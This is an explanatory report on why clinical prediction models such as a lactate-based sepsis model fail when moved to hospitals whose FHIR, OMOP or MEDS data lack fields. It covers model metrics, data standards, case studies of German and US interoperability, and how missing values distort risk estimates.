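# Transferring clinical prediction models between hospitals that record different data fields

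## Prediction models, hospital records and shared data standards

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, some condition. Its inputs, called predictors, are items from the hospital record, such as age, blood pressure or an earlier diagnosis. The development hospital is the one whose past patients' data were used to train the model. A receiving hospital is one that later wants to use the model on its own patients, and it may not record the same items.

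A model for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, might depend heavily on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The hospital that developed the model measures lactate routinely. Doctors at the receiving hospital treat similar patients and order lactate tests too, but the data feed that will supply the model has no lactate field, perhaps because nobody connected the bedside analyser to it, so the model lacks this input for every patient.

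The example is hypothetical, but gaps in lactate data are common. In *Trends and Predictors of 90-Day Sepsis-Associated Readmissions Among Adults Hospitalized With Sepsis*, the share of sepsis hospitalizations without a lactate status rose from 32.9% in 2018 to 50.4% in 2025. The data had no hospital identifiers, so they can't show whether the gaps were spread across all hospitals or came from hospitals that lacked the field. Timing also matters. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a study of an emergency department alert, found that fewer than 5% of patients without sepsis had a lactate result within an hour. Because so few had results, lactate could not separate septic patients from the rest, although many clinicians had expected it to.

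### How a model turns predictors into a risk

Many clinical prediction models are logistic regressions. With two predictors, age in years and lactate in millimoles per litre, the model first computes a weighted sum:

z = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × lactate

and then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum z is the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Training finds the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best fit the development hospital's past patients. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are −6, 0.04 and 0.5. A 70-year-old with a lactate of 4 has z = −6 + 2.8 + 2 = −1.2, which gives a risk of about 23%. With a lactate of 1, the same patient has z = −2.7 and a risk of about 6%. Each extra unit of lactate multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the lactate value is missing, a hospital cannot calculate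 z unless someone chooses a substitute value.

The quality of such risks depends on two properties. The first, discrimination, is how well the model ranks patients, and the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two septic patients have predicted risks of 23% and 10%, and three other patients have 12%, 6% and 4%. The septic patient has the higher risk in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, many medical papers report the same quantity as the C-statistic.

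Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. If 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to have sepsis. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes the predictions badly wrong. The simplest check divides the number of observed cases by the number expected (the O/E ratio). A more detailed check fits a new logistic regression with the model's z as the only predictor, so that the log-odds of the outcome equal a + b × z. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b below 1 indicates that predicted risks are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

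External validation means measuring a model's discrimination and calibration on patients from outside the development setting. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports how a sepsis model meant for primary care performed on data from two Dutch hospitals. At a teaching hospital in the south, with 440 patients, a simplified version of the model reached a C-statistic of 0.80 and the full version 0.84, so both ranked patients well. But the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratios were 1.4 and 1.5, meaning the hospital saw 40 to 50% more sepsis than predicted. At an academic centre in the north, with 1,340 patients, the C-statistic was 0.70.

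### From the bedside to a feature table

A lactate result goes through several steps before a prediction model can use it. A nurse draws blood, and an analyser measures a lactate of 4.0. The laboratory's computer system stores the result, usually under a name or number that only this hospital uses. An extraction program then copies selected data from this and many other systems into a research database or a live feed. Somebody maps the local name or number to a code that people outside the hospital understand. Finally, another program builds the feature table, with one row per patient and one column per predictor.

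That last step involves choices, because a column headed "lactate" could hold the latest value, the highest value in six hours or the average over a day, and these are different predictors. *MEDS-Tab* (Oufattole, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2024) automated the step and let researchers vary the time window and aggregation method across tens of thousands of columns. The program can only summarise the data it receives, so it cannot recover lactate results that the extraction program never copied.

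The early steps are also the least uniform. *New implementation of data standards for AI in oncology* (García-Lezana, Bobowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that gathered cancer data across five European countries, and reports that hospital systems usually keep their data in locally designed stores, mostly in unstructured form. Shared standards are meant to make the later steps less dependent on local practices.

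### FHIR and its linked records

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards organisation Health Level Seven International (HL7), is the most widely used standard for exchanging health data. It divides a patient's record into small typed records called resources. In a scoping review of 31 studies on data models built on FHIR, Tabari, Costagliola and colleagues (2024) found that researchers used the Observation resource most often, followed by Condition and Patient.

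Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a fever. In FHIR, a Patient resource holds her date of birth and sex. An Encounter represents the visit, a Condition the pneumonia the doctor diagnoses, and an Observation her lactate of 4.0. Links called references join these four records into one chart. The Encounter, Condition and Observation each point to the Patient, and the Condition and Observation also point to the Encounter. To find the lactate from this visit, a program looks for lactate Observations that point to this Encounter.

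HL7 fixes which parts of a resource are compulsory, in HL7's *Resource Encounter*, *Resource Condition* and *Resource Observation*. Surprisingly few are.

| Resource | In the example | Compulsory parts | Some optional parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | The emergency visit | Status; class, such as emergency or inpatient | Link to the patient; start and end time |
| Condition | Pneumonia | Link to the patient | Diagnosis code; link to the Encounter; date of onset |
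| Observation | Lactate of 4.0 | Status; code for the type of observation | Value; link to the patient; link to the Encounter; time |

A lactate Observation with no value, no patient and no visit is still valid under HL7's base standard. The standard includes a field for recording why a value is missing, but that field is also optional.

Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that "FHIR standardizes interfaces but not content". They describe a patient who has one Encounter for the emergency visit and a second for the hospital stay that followed. Of the three medication orders in that chart, two link to a separate Medication resource and one contains the drug information itself. A program that only follows links would miss the drug in that order.

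HL7 deliberately designed FHIR to allow variation. It calls FHIR a "platform specification", a common base that countries, projects, software vendors and single hospitals adapt, mainly through profiles. A profile is a set of rules that narrows a resource for a particular use. It can make an optional part compulsory, for example by requiring every Observation to point to a patient, or rule a part out altogether. It can also fix the codes, as in the blood pressure profile, which splits the reading into two components, each with its own code. A profile cannot loosen the base standard, so no profile can drop the Condition's link to its patient. Two hospitals that follow FHIR under different profiles can still send quite different sets of data.

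These rules come from Release 4 of the standard. HL7 has since published Release 5, but Release 4 still matters in practice. Participants at a June 2026 workshop held by gematik, Germany's digital health agency, were told that the European Health Data Space, the EU's framework for sharing health records, names only Release 4, and that Release 6 will not appear before the end of 2027 (*FHIR R6 Workshop im Juni*, 2026).

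### Code systems

A resource structures a fact, and a code system provides a standard code that lets other computers identify it. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes) covers laboratory tests and other measurements, such as systolic blood pressure (8480-6). ICD (the International Classification of Diseases) sorts diagnoses into categories that hospitals use for statistics and billing. In the American version of its tenth edition, pain in the right shoulder is M25.511. SNOMED CT is a much broader vocabulary of clinical terms. Its terms are arranged in hierarchies, and users can combine them into more specific ones. García-Lezana and colleagues used SNOMED CT for general clinical concepts and LOINC for some of the tests.

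The coding systems overlap but do not match one to one. An ICD category may correspond to several SNOMED CT terms, and a SNOMED CT term to several ICD categories, so translating a diagnosis can make it less precise. In FHIR, HL7 offers LOINC for Observations only as an example, so a hospital can label lactate with its own code and still send a valid record.

### OMOP and MEDS

Unlike FHIR, the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) common data model was designed for statistical analysis. It combines a fixed layout of tables, such as those for people, visits, diagnoses and measurements, with a shared vocabulary. Reich and Ostropolets stress in *Standardized Vocabularies* that the research network behind OMOP standardises the content of the data as well as the format. If every hospital stores a diagnosis in the same table under the same code, a researcher can write one analysis and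 send it to all of them without patient data leaving the hospitals.

HL7's *Common Challenges When Transforming FHIR to OMOP* explains that FHIR is used to exchange data during care, while OMOP is used for research on data already collected. It also notes that most sources of such data do not start out as FHIR. A hospital that converts FHIR to OMOP is therefore often converting its data for the second time, and each conversion can lose information.

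The Medical Event Data Standard, MEDS, is newer and far simpler. Arnrich, Choi and colleagues proposed it as a minimal format for machine learning in *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*. A fuller account appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in May 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *Columbia-Led Team Develops Open-Source Framework*. A MEDS file lists events, one per row, each with a patient number, a time, a code and, if there is one, a value. An example row in MEDS's *Medical Event Data Standard* records a value of 1.4 on laboratory test 51237 for patient 12345678, at 11:38 on 12 February 2178 (the date is shifted to protect privacy). OMOP, by comparison, has about 400 fields in 40 tables, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*.

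MEDS is simple, but it does not convert hospitals' codes to a shared standard. Test 51237, for example, is one hospital's own number, and although a companion file can list the matching LOINC code, MEDS does not require it. Diagnosis codes also vary. According to *FoMoH* (2025), a comparison of large models trained on health records, OMOP stores conditions under standard SNOMED codes, while the usual conversion from OMOP to MEDS returns to the source codes, such as ICD. A model trained on one set of codes will not work with the other without a translation.

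MEDS is also designed for sharing training code between hospitals, not finished models. Its designers assume, as MIT Jameel Clinic explains, that each hospital will train its own model on its own data. This avoids the sepsis model's problem at a hospital with enough patients to train on, but it does not help one that wants to use the existing model. None of the three standards would have exposed the gap by itself, because a data set with no lactate results can still be valid FHIR, OMOP or MEDS.

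### Population, meaning and fields

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the cause may be a difference in the patients, in what the data mean or in which fields are recorded. These causes need different remedies but are easy to confuse because they often occur together.

The two Dutch hospitals had different populations. The median age was 71 at the first and 65 at the second, and 37% of patients had sepsis at the first, compared with 26% at the second. But the hospitals' data also used different definitions of sepsis, the older Sepsis-2 at the first and the newer Sepsis-3 at the second. The difference between C-statistics of 0.80 and 0.70 therefore has at least two possible explanations, population and definition, which cannot be separated using these figures alone.

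Predictors can change meaning in the same way. HL7 notes that organisations vary substantially in what they count as a new Encounter. One hospital may open an Encounter each time a practitioner visits the bedside, while another may open one for the whole stay. A model that uses "number of encounters in the past year" would run at both hospitals without an error message, but at the first, a patient with one long admission would look like someone who is admitted frequently.

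The problem with the sepsis model, and the subject of this report, is that hospitals record different fields. The hospital's data have no lactate column, which is a different problem from having lactate values that are unusual or have another meaning. Adjusting the model to a new population does not solve this. Raising b₀ would correct risks that are too low for every patient, but it cannot distinguish a 70-year-old with a lactate level of 1 from another with a level of 4 if the hospital's data do not include lactate.

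Sometimes a field appears to be missing only because a hospital has stored it in a different place. García-Lezana and colleagues stored each patient's diagnosis, cancer or a benign lesion, as a Condition, though an Observation would also have been defensible. A program written for their data would not find the diagnosis at a hospital that stored it as an Observation, even if that hospital had recorded it for every patient.

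## Why hospitals on the same standard hold different data fields

A lactate result can be missing from a model's input for five reasons. The doctor may never order the test. Someone may record the result only in a free-text note. The laboratory system may store it under a local name that nobody has mapped to the standard. The hospital may map the result but not release it through the interface that supplies the model. Or the interface may release it in a form that the model's program is not written to read. The model receives the same empty column in every case, but the possible repairs depend on the cause, and no repair can supply a result for a test that nobody ordered.

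### From the order to the interface

*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that whether a laboratory value exists depends on the patient's condition and the hospital's procedures. For example, a hospital whose sepsis protocol calls for a lactate test in every suspected case will have a value for nearly all of those patients, while a hospital that leaves the decision to the doctor will have values mainly for patients who looked ill. Practice also changes over time. Albu and colleagues warn that it may jeopardize a project if a hospital recorded a key predictor for a limited period and then stopped.

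Even when a doctor orders a test, the result may be recorded only in free text. A doctor who reads a lactate of 4.0 off a bedside analyser might type "lactate 4.0, repeat in two hours" into the progress note and enter it nowhere else. FHIR has a resource for such notes, DocumentReference, so the receiving program may well get the sentence. But a logistic regression needs the value as a number in a column, so a person or another program has to extract it from the note first.

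Someone can match a laboratory's local name for a test to a standard code inside the record software, during extraction, or later, when a researcher prepares the data. Lactate may therefore have a LOINC code in a hospital's research database but only a local number in its live feed. Some records never get a proper code. In *Data quality and timeliness analysis for post-vaccination adverse event cases*, Deady, Duncan and colleagues (2024) collected FHIR records on 283 patients with suspected vaccine side effects from 11 American health organisations. Among the Observations, diagnoses, medications and allergies, some had no code or a code of 0.

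The same study shows that a hospital can hold a correctly coded result and still not release it. All 11 organisations used record software from Epic, the largest American vendor, but their permission rules differed. Some approved access one resource type at a time, while others required separate approval for each subcategory. Every FHIR interface is supposed to publish a capability statement, a machine-readable list of what it can deliver. In Epic's software, a second layer of security on the database could block records that the statement listed as available. The only way to find out which records were blocked was to go through the approvals with each organisation's IT staff and test until the data came through.

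Finally, the interface may return lactate in an unexpected form. LOINC has separate codes for lactate in arterial blood, venous blood and plasma, and a program that searches for only one code will miss results stored under the others. A misread unit can cause a larger error than a missing value. With the illustrative weights used earlier, a 70-year-old with a lactate of 4.0 millimoles per litre has a sepsis risk of about 23%. The same result is 36 in milligrams per decilitre, and a program that ignores the unit would compute a risk of almost 100%.

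### The features of FHIR that permit gaps

HL7 gives every part of a resource a cardinality, meaning the smallest and largest number of times it may occur. In an Observation, the code is marked 1..1, so it must occur exactly once, while the value is marked 0..1, so it may occur once or not at all. A lactate record without a lactate value is therefore valid.

Profiles also mark some elements "must support", which is easy to misread as a guarantee that the element will contain data. In the American profiles, as Deady and colleagues explain, the marking means that the sender's software must be able to fill the element. The sender may leave the element out if the hospital has no data for it.

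| Marking | Duty on the sender | What arrives if the hospital never recorded the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0..1 | None | Nothing |
| 0..1, must support | Software must be able to send it | Nothing |
| 1..1 | Every record must contain it | A stated reason for the absence, a placeholder, or no record at all |

A vendor can satisfy "must support" for a field that a hospital's staff never fill in. Cardinality rules apply only to records that exist, so a profile can require every lactate Observation to contain a value without requiring a hospital to send any such Observations.

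Code lists have four levels of strictness, called binding strengths. Under a "required" binding, the sender must pick a code from the list. An "extensible" binding allows another code if nothing on the list fits, and "preferred" and "example" bindings let the sender use any code. Organisations seem to follow these rules closely. In the vaccine records, nearly all the main codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests came from the standard lists prescribed in the American profiles. For the care setting, the body site of an injection and the route of administration, where the lists are only suggestions, the organisations always used local codes.

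A project that needs a field FHIR lacks can add one as an extension. *FHIRconnect* (Kohler, Piera-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count in which extensions made up about 35% of the fields in FHIR projects, and four out of five of those extensions were not standardised. If the development hospital kept a predictor in its own extension, the receiving hospital probably has no field of that name, even if its doctors record the same fact.

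FHIR also offers several valid ways to represent one fact. The German university hospitals share a set of FHIR profiles called the Core Data Set. *Uncovering Harmonization Potential in Health Care Data Through Iterative Refinement* (Rosenau, 2024) describes six ways to record in these profiles that a patient was prescribed or took a drug. A hospital can use a resource for the prescription, for the confirmed administration or for a statement that the patient takes the drug. Each of these can either contain the drug's code or link to a separate Medication resource. The national search portal for these data could handle only one of the six, a confirmed administration with a link to a Medication. A search would have shown no drugs given at a hospital that used one of the other five instead.

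### Why HL7 left FHIR loose

HL7 designed FHIR according to what implementers call the 80/20 rule. The base standard should meet about 80% of the need for data exchange, and profiles and extensions should cover the rest. FHIR resources therefore contain only the information that most record systems already hold. The designers of openEHR, another health data standard, instead try to include every field that anyone might need. Kohler and colleagues found eight fields in the openEHR model of a medical procedure that have no counterpart in the FHIR model.

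The argument for the looser design is that hospitals can comply with it. Löbe, Draeger and colleagues admit in *Pitfalls in Analyzing FHIR Data from Different University Hospitals* that very specific profiles are tempting because they would make analysis easier. But strict rules suit only one purpose, so each new use would need its own profiles, and the hospitals that supply the data would have to meet them all.

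Compulsory fields can also make data less complete or less accurate. If a profile required the time of the blood draw for every lactate result, a hospital whose laboratory system does not store that time would have to rebuild the system, withhold thousands of good lactate values, or make up the times. Hospitals do make up values to fill compulsory fields. Löbe and colleagues found patients with birth dates of 1 January 1900 and 11 November 1111, which staff or software had entered because the field could not stay empty. The records did not use FHIR's way of marking a missing value, so a program that computes age from the birth date would treat the second patient as more than 900 years old. Other hospitals leave compulsory fields empty. Rosenau found records of drug administration without the compulsory status, so nobody could tell whether the patient had received the drug.

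A strict profile makes more sense for a single prediction model than for a national standard. A model with ten predictors needs only a short profile, and its developers know which codes and units they want. But a hospital with twenty such models might have to satisfy twenty profiles.

### A search for one heart marker in Germany

Löbe and colleagues' 2023 report is a useful test case because the hospitals had done so much to agree beforehand. Through the Medical Informatics Initiative, a government-funded programme, 37 German university hospitals had adopted the Core Data Set and agreed to use international code systems. Researchers then tried to use the data to answer a real but deliberately simple clinical question, which was what blood level of NT-proBNP would be a suitable marker for heart conditions such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), given a patient's age and sex.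 NT-proBNP is a protein fragment that the heart releases under strain, and doctors measure it to detect heart failure.

They needed only demographic data, hospital stays, diagnoses and laboratory results. The team wrote search programs and sent them to the hospitals, which ran them locally and forwarded de-identified results to a central site.

Some hospitals returned no NT-proBNP results, although practically every university laboratory measures it. LOINC has seven codes for NT-proBNP, which differ in details such as specimen type, and the program did not search for all of them. Mismatched profiles also produced empty results, because the program looked for hospital stays labelled with the German profile for a "facility contact", but some hospitals had used FHIR's generic Encounter. In both cases the laboratory had measured NT-proBNP and the hospital had released the result, but a researcher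 who trusted the output would have concluded that the hospital did not record it.

The values that did arrive came in nine units. Some of these were equivalent, such as picograms per millilitre and nanograms per litre, but a program still has to recognise this. Very high values caused a subtler problem. An analyser that cannot measure above 2,000 reports "more than 2,000", which FHIR stores as the number 2,000 with a separate "greater than" sign. If a program ignores the sign, the most severe cases look milder than they are, and doctors care most about the extremes for NT-proBNP.

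The search also returned diagnoses it should have left out. Early versions of the program counted diagnoses that doctors had ruled out, because it did not read the field that records this. The code for atrial fibrillation, I48, has several subcodes, and FHIR searches do not allow a wildcard for all of them, so the program had to list each one. Some hospitals' servers could not process the long list and returned every diagnosis the patient had ever received.

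Coverage over time was also patchy. In one example, the laboratory values ran from 2020 to 2022, while the medication data covered 2019 and 2020 and then resumed only in July 2022. A model that used both would have had them together for less than half of the period, although a list of the hospital's fields would have shown both as present. Löbe and colleagues do not count how many hospitals had each problem. The network was still under construction, so some of these faults may have been temporary, but the seven codes and nine units are not, because they come from LOINC and laboratory practice.

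### Laboratory values and billing codes

Rosenau's study provides counts for 20 of these hospitals. Data protection rules prevented a central check, so each hospital ran a validation program on its own server and shared summary statistics but no patient data. The program tested up to 500 records for each profile at three levels: the base FHIR standard, the Core Data Set, and a stricter set of profiles that described what the national search portal could find. A failure at either of the first two levels was an error by the hospital, while a record that failed only the third was valid but could not be found through the portal.

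Diagnoses, procedures and drugs had largely uniform codes, which Rosenau attributes to German billing law. Hospitals must code diagnoses in the German version of ICD to get paid. The Core Data Set also allowed SNOMED CT for diagnoses, but as of March 2023 none of the 20 hospitals had used it, so a model with SNOMED CT diagnoses as predictors would have had no data for those predictors at any of them.

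Even the uniform codes had trivial gaps. Five hospitals wrote procedure codes with capital letters, but the portal's case-sensitive search looked for lower-case ones, so it missed those procedures.

Laboratory results matched the portal's profile much less well. The study found 368 LOINC codes for numerical tests where at least one hospital's data did not match. A diagnosis needs only a code, but a laboratory result needs a code, a number and a unit that fit together. LOINC offers units only as examples. The portal took its expected units from a catalogue that one of the four hospital consortia had compiled, and nobody had to follow it.

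Many of the mismatches were small. In 59 cases, the units differed in whether litre was written with a capital or small "l". Some hospitals used the Greek letter µ for "micro" where the standard has a "u". Hospitals in eastern Germany still used units such as "Gpt/L", for billions of particles per litre, which the international unit system does not include. Other units differed by a power of ten, such as micrograms per decilitre and milligrams per litre. Rosenau estimates that simple measures could resolve 298 of the 368 discrepancies, or 81%.

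This is encouraging for moving models between such hospitals, but the figure covers only tests that had already passed most of the five points. The validation program could not check results that existed only in a doctor's note or never got a LOINC code, so a hospital that released no lactate results would have produced no lactate errors. The samples were also small, with at most 500 laboratory records per hospital, yet 15 of the 20 hospitals had tests outside the portal's list of about 300 common codes.

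### The American minimum data set

In the United States, the federal government sets minimum data requirements by certifying record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, publishes a list of data elements called the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI). A companion set of FHIR profiles, US Core, specifies how to represent them. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals receive a financial incentive to use certified software, according to MITRE's *ONC Certification Program*. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* states that certified systems support care at more than 96% of American hospitals.

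The USCDI list has grown from 52 data elements in Version 1 to 94 in Version 3 and 156 in the draft of Version 7, according to ONC's *Draft USCDI Version 7* (2026). Version 3 became compulsory for certification on 1 January 2026. But an element is broader than a predictor. For example, the laboratory section has general entries such as "test" and "value/result" and does not name lactate. Certification also requires only that software be able to exchange these elements, not that hospitals record them.

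Several versions of the standard are in use at once. ONC's *Standards Version Advancement Process Approved Standards for 2026* (2026) lists a slightly revised Version 3.1 of USCDI and release 6.1.0 of US Core as the regulatory versions. Since 29 August 2026, vendors have also been free to adopt USCDI Version 6 and US Core 9.0.0. ONC's *Advancements in Health IT* (2026) adds that releases 7 and 8 of US Core remain available. Vendors asked for this flexibility, which spares them a yearly upgrade. For a model's developer, however, a system "certified to US Core" could now be using any of four releases.

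ONC (2026) released USCDI Version 7 on 23 July with 31 new or revised elements, some of which the compulsory list still lacks. One is medication administration, the record that a nurse gave a drug, with its dose and time. The compulsory profiles cover medication orders, which do not prove that the patient received the drug, and the time of the first antibiotic dose may matter a good deal for a sepsis model. Another new element, the reason staff did not carry out a planned activity, could help explain some missing results. However, software need only exchange it for procedures, immunisations and medications, so a cancelled lactate test may still be unexplained. Fifteen of the 31 elements, including specimen collection time, were already part of standards required for certification.

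In October 2026 the government cut 14 health IT certification criteria and revised seven others to make certification easier (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The changes start to take effect in late December, 60 days after publication (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*), so it is too early to tell whether they will alter the fields that hospitals release.

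### From paper coverage to delivered data

FHIR has no place for some of the data that users need. In *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition*, Bikkanuri, Robins and colleagues (2024) searched FHIR and US Core for each item that American hospitals report to three national registries. Two people matched the items independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found matches for 71% of the 288 items in the trauma registry, 75% of the 206 in the stroke registry and 92% of the 274 in the surgery registry. The surgery registry consists mostly of diagnoses and procedures, which FHIR covers well, while more than a fifth of the trauma items are administrative.

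These percentages are upper limits. An item counted as available if FHIR had a suitable field or if someone could derive it from several fields. Deriving the time of a CT scan, for example, requires the procedure's code, its time and a link to the right hospital stay. Bikkanuri and colleagues did not check whether their own hospital's system filled any of these fields, and they call the rates optimistic.

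The vaccine study went a step further, by comparing the items on the government's vaccine side-effect form with both US Core and Epic's actual interface. Some of the items that the version of US Core in force at the time did not require were these:

| Item on the form | Next version of US Core | Epic's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Dose number in the series | Not included | Not supported |
| Vaccine lot number | Not included | Optional |
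| Manufacturer | Not included | Optional |
| Onset date of a diagnosis made at a visit | Included | Not supported |
| Date of death | Included | Optional |
| Reaction to an earlier vaccine | Not included | Not supported |

The "next version" was based on USCDI Version 3, so certified software should by now be able to send onset dates. Epic's interface already gave at least some support for 27 of 31 tests on information that the form requires, while current or upcoming US Core rules covered 23. But no record from any of the 11 organisations included the dose number.

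A supported field could still be empty, depending on where the patient had received care. The organisations had lot numbers for every vaccine they had administered, but often lacked the lot number, manufacturer and injection site for vaccines that patients reported from memory. Lactate values could be missing for the same reason when a patient is transferred and the first hospital's results arrive as a letter. All 11 organisations were volunteers with relatively advanced technology, so others may have larger gaps.

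An interface can also fail when a developer requests many patients' records at once, which is necessary to train or test a model. American rules require certified software to offer these bulk exports. In *Real world performance of the 21st Century Cures Act*, Jones, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) tested them from April to September 2023 at four hospitals and one health information exchange, an organisation that pools records from many providers. Each site tried to export six resource types: Patient, Encounter, Condition, Observation, MedicationRequest and DocumentReference.

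| Site | Software | Outcome of the bulk export |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oracle Cerner | All six types, after two months of work on errors that missing data elements had caused |
| 2 | Epic | All six types |
| 3 | Epic | No Encounters or DocumentReferences; in a larger run, no Observations either |
| 4 | Epic | No DocumentReferences |
| 5 | Custom-built | All six types |

The larger run at site 3 covered 4,217 patients and returned more than a million diagnoses and more than a million medication orders, but no laboratory results or vital signs, because these are all Observations. A developer unaware of the error might have concluded that the hospital had no laboratory data. In a smaller test, the site obtained all six types by requesting data for one patient at a time. At site 1, exports at first stopped when they reached a missing element, and the data already collected were lost.

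Jones and colleagues had picked sites with strong IT teams, and the export software was new at the time. Vendors may well have fixed these faults since. Newer figures would settle this, and SMART Health IT, the group behind the export tools, is trying to collect them. Its *BulkUP* invites hospitals to submit their export logs and data-quality measures from a program called CumulusQ, but it presents no results from these submissions yet.

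### Finding where a field dropped out

A receiving hospital with an empty lactate column needs to know which of the five points is responsible, but an ordinary data table does not record this. *EHRSummarizer* (Kazemzadeh, Minaifar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple remedy for software that summarises patient records, in which the program labels each type of data. "Queried-empty" means that the request worked but returned nothing, "unavailable" that the interface does not offer this type of data, and "error" that the request failed or timed out. Another label marks data that the program never requested. Kazemzadeh and colleagues work for health technology companies and have not yet tested the idea in practice.

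With such labels, the failed export at site 3 would have been labelled "error" instead of looking like a hospital without a laboratory. "Queried-empty" is less informative because it has several possible causes: nobody ordered the test, the result is in a note, or the test has no standard code or a different code from the one requested. To tell these apart, someone has to ask the laboratory how many lactate tests it ran last month. If it ran several hundred, the hospital has the data and can look for where they were lost. If it ran none, the model will have to do without lactate.

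## How a predictor can be absent and what that does to the risk estimate

When lactate is missing, a model that uses it still needs a value in its place. The error in the risk estimate depends partly on that value, and also on whether lactate is missing for a few patients or all of them and whether anyone can see that it is missing.

### Absent values, absent fields and hidden absence

A value is absent when a hospital normally records a predictor but is missing it for some patients. For example, a patient has no lactate result if their blood sample clots on the way to the laboratory. A field is absent when the predictor is missing for every patient at a hospital. Many fields can be absent at once. *SHIFT* (2026) describes tests of lung cancer survival models on American patients whose data lacked 175 of the 197 genomic features used in training.

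A hidden absence is a missing fact recorded as "no" or zero, so nobody can tell it is missing. It can affect one patient or a whole hospital. A missing lactate is usually easy to notice, because it appears as an empty cell or as a zero, which no living patient has. Missing diagnoses are very hard to notice. Hospitals record the diseases patients have and seldom the ones they don't have, so the program that builds the feature table typically writes 1 if it finds a diabetes code and 0 if it finds none.

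Some cases are harder to classify. If a doctor orders no lactate test because the patient looks well, the result is an absent value, even though the omission was deliberate, because the hospital measures lactate in other patients. It becomes a hidden absence if a program fills in a normal result without recording that it did so. One common way of filling gaps in yes-or-no predictors does something similar by replacing a missing category with the most frequent one. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) note in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages* that people sometimes call this the "risk factor absent" approach.

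Suppose a clinic diagnosed a patient's diabetes but never told the hospital. The hospital has a diabetes field and uses it, but this patient's entry is 0, just as it would be for someone without diabetes. Counting empty cells won't find this hidden absence. The hospital would need outside information, such as the rate of diabetes in the region, even to suspect a problem.

### Reasons for missing values

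Statisticians also classify missing values by what determines whether a value is missing. The examples here are invented.

| Mechanism | What the chance of a missing value depends on | Example for lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Neither recorded nor unrecorded data | The analyser breaks down now and then |
| Missing at random | Recorded data only | Doctors test every patient with a recorded fever and a third of the others |
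| Missing not at random | Unrecorded data, possibly the missing value itself | Doctors test patients who look grey and clammy, and nobody writes this down |

The last mechanism is probably common in hospitals. Stokes, Do and colleagues point out in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness* (2025) that a doctor's decision to order a test may depend on symptoms that never enter the record. Nobody can check this from the data alone, because doing so would require the missing information.

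For prediction, it is more important whether the absence of a value is itself related to the patient's risk. If it is, the missingness is informative. For example, a general practitioner may have no cholesterol result for a patient whose risk of heart disease looked too low to justify the test. Groenwold explains in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (2020) that this patient probably has a better outlook than one with a result, whatever the result is. Groenwold also cites a study in which, for many common laboratory tests, the time of the request predicted death within three years better than the result did. The literature also uses the terms "informative presence" and "informative observation", as in a review of methods by Sisk, Lin and colleagues, *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (2020).

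A missing value can also indicate higher risk. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury from whether a patient takes blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer the question, so an injury is more likely when the answer is missing. Sometimes a value is missing because of unequal access to measurements (*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, 2026), rather than because of the doctor's judgement or the illness. A model that lowers its risk estimate when a value is missing would then underestimate the risk of people who could not get the test.

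The absence of a value can help predict the outcome even when the value is "missing at random". The development hospital's data include the outcomes, so a value can be missing because of the outcome and still count as missing at random. If brain injury alone determined which patients could answer a question, the answers would be missing at random in those data. But a doctor who does not yet know which patients have an injury could learn a lot from which answers are missing.

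Catoire and colleagues therefore separate two risks that a model can aim to estimate:

- Pr(outcome | recorded values)
- Pr(outcome | recorded values, and which values are recorded)

A risk estimate that uses both the recorded values and which values are missing is more accurate than one that uses the recorded values alone, as long as the reasons values are missing stay the same. If those reasons change between the model's development and its use, the resulting error can cancel the gain in accuracy, whereas a sound estimate from the recorded values alone is unaffected.

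If a hospital records lactate for nobody, the absence doesn't depend on the patient, so lactate is missing completely at random within that hospital. Data missing this way are usually considered harmless because the recorded values are a fair sample of the missing ones, but that reasoning doesn't apply when the hospital has no recorded values.

### A default value in place of lactate

Consider an invented model with lactate as its only predictor:

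log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 0.5 × lactate

The hospital sends an alert when the risk is 10% or more. A patient with a lactate of 6 has log-odds of −1 and a risk of 27%, so the alert goes off. If the receiving hospital has no lactate field and its program fills in 1, a normal value, the log-odds are −3.5 and the risk is 2.9%, so no alert goes off for this patient or any other.

| Number in the lactate column | Risk | Result at a 10% threshold |
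|---|---|---|
| 6, the patient's true value | 27% | Alert |
| 0 for everybody | 1.8% | No alerts |
| 1 for everybody | 2.9% | No alerts |
| 2 for everybody | 4.7% | No alerts |
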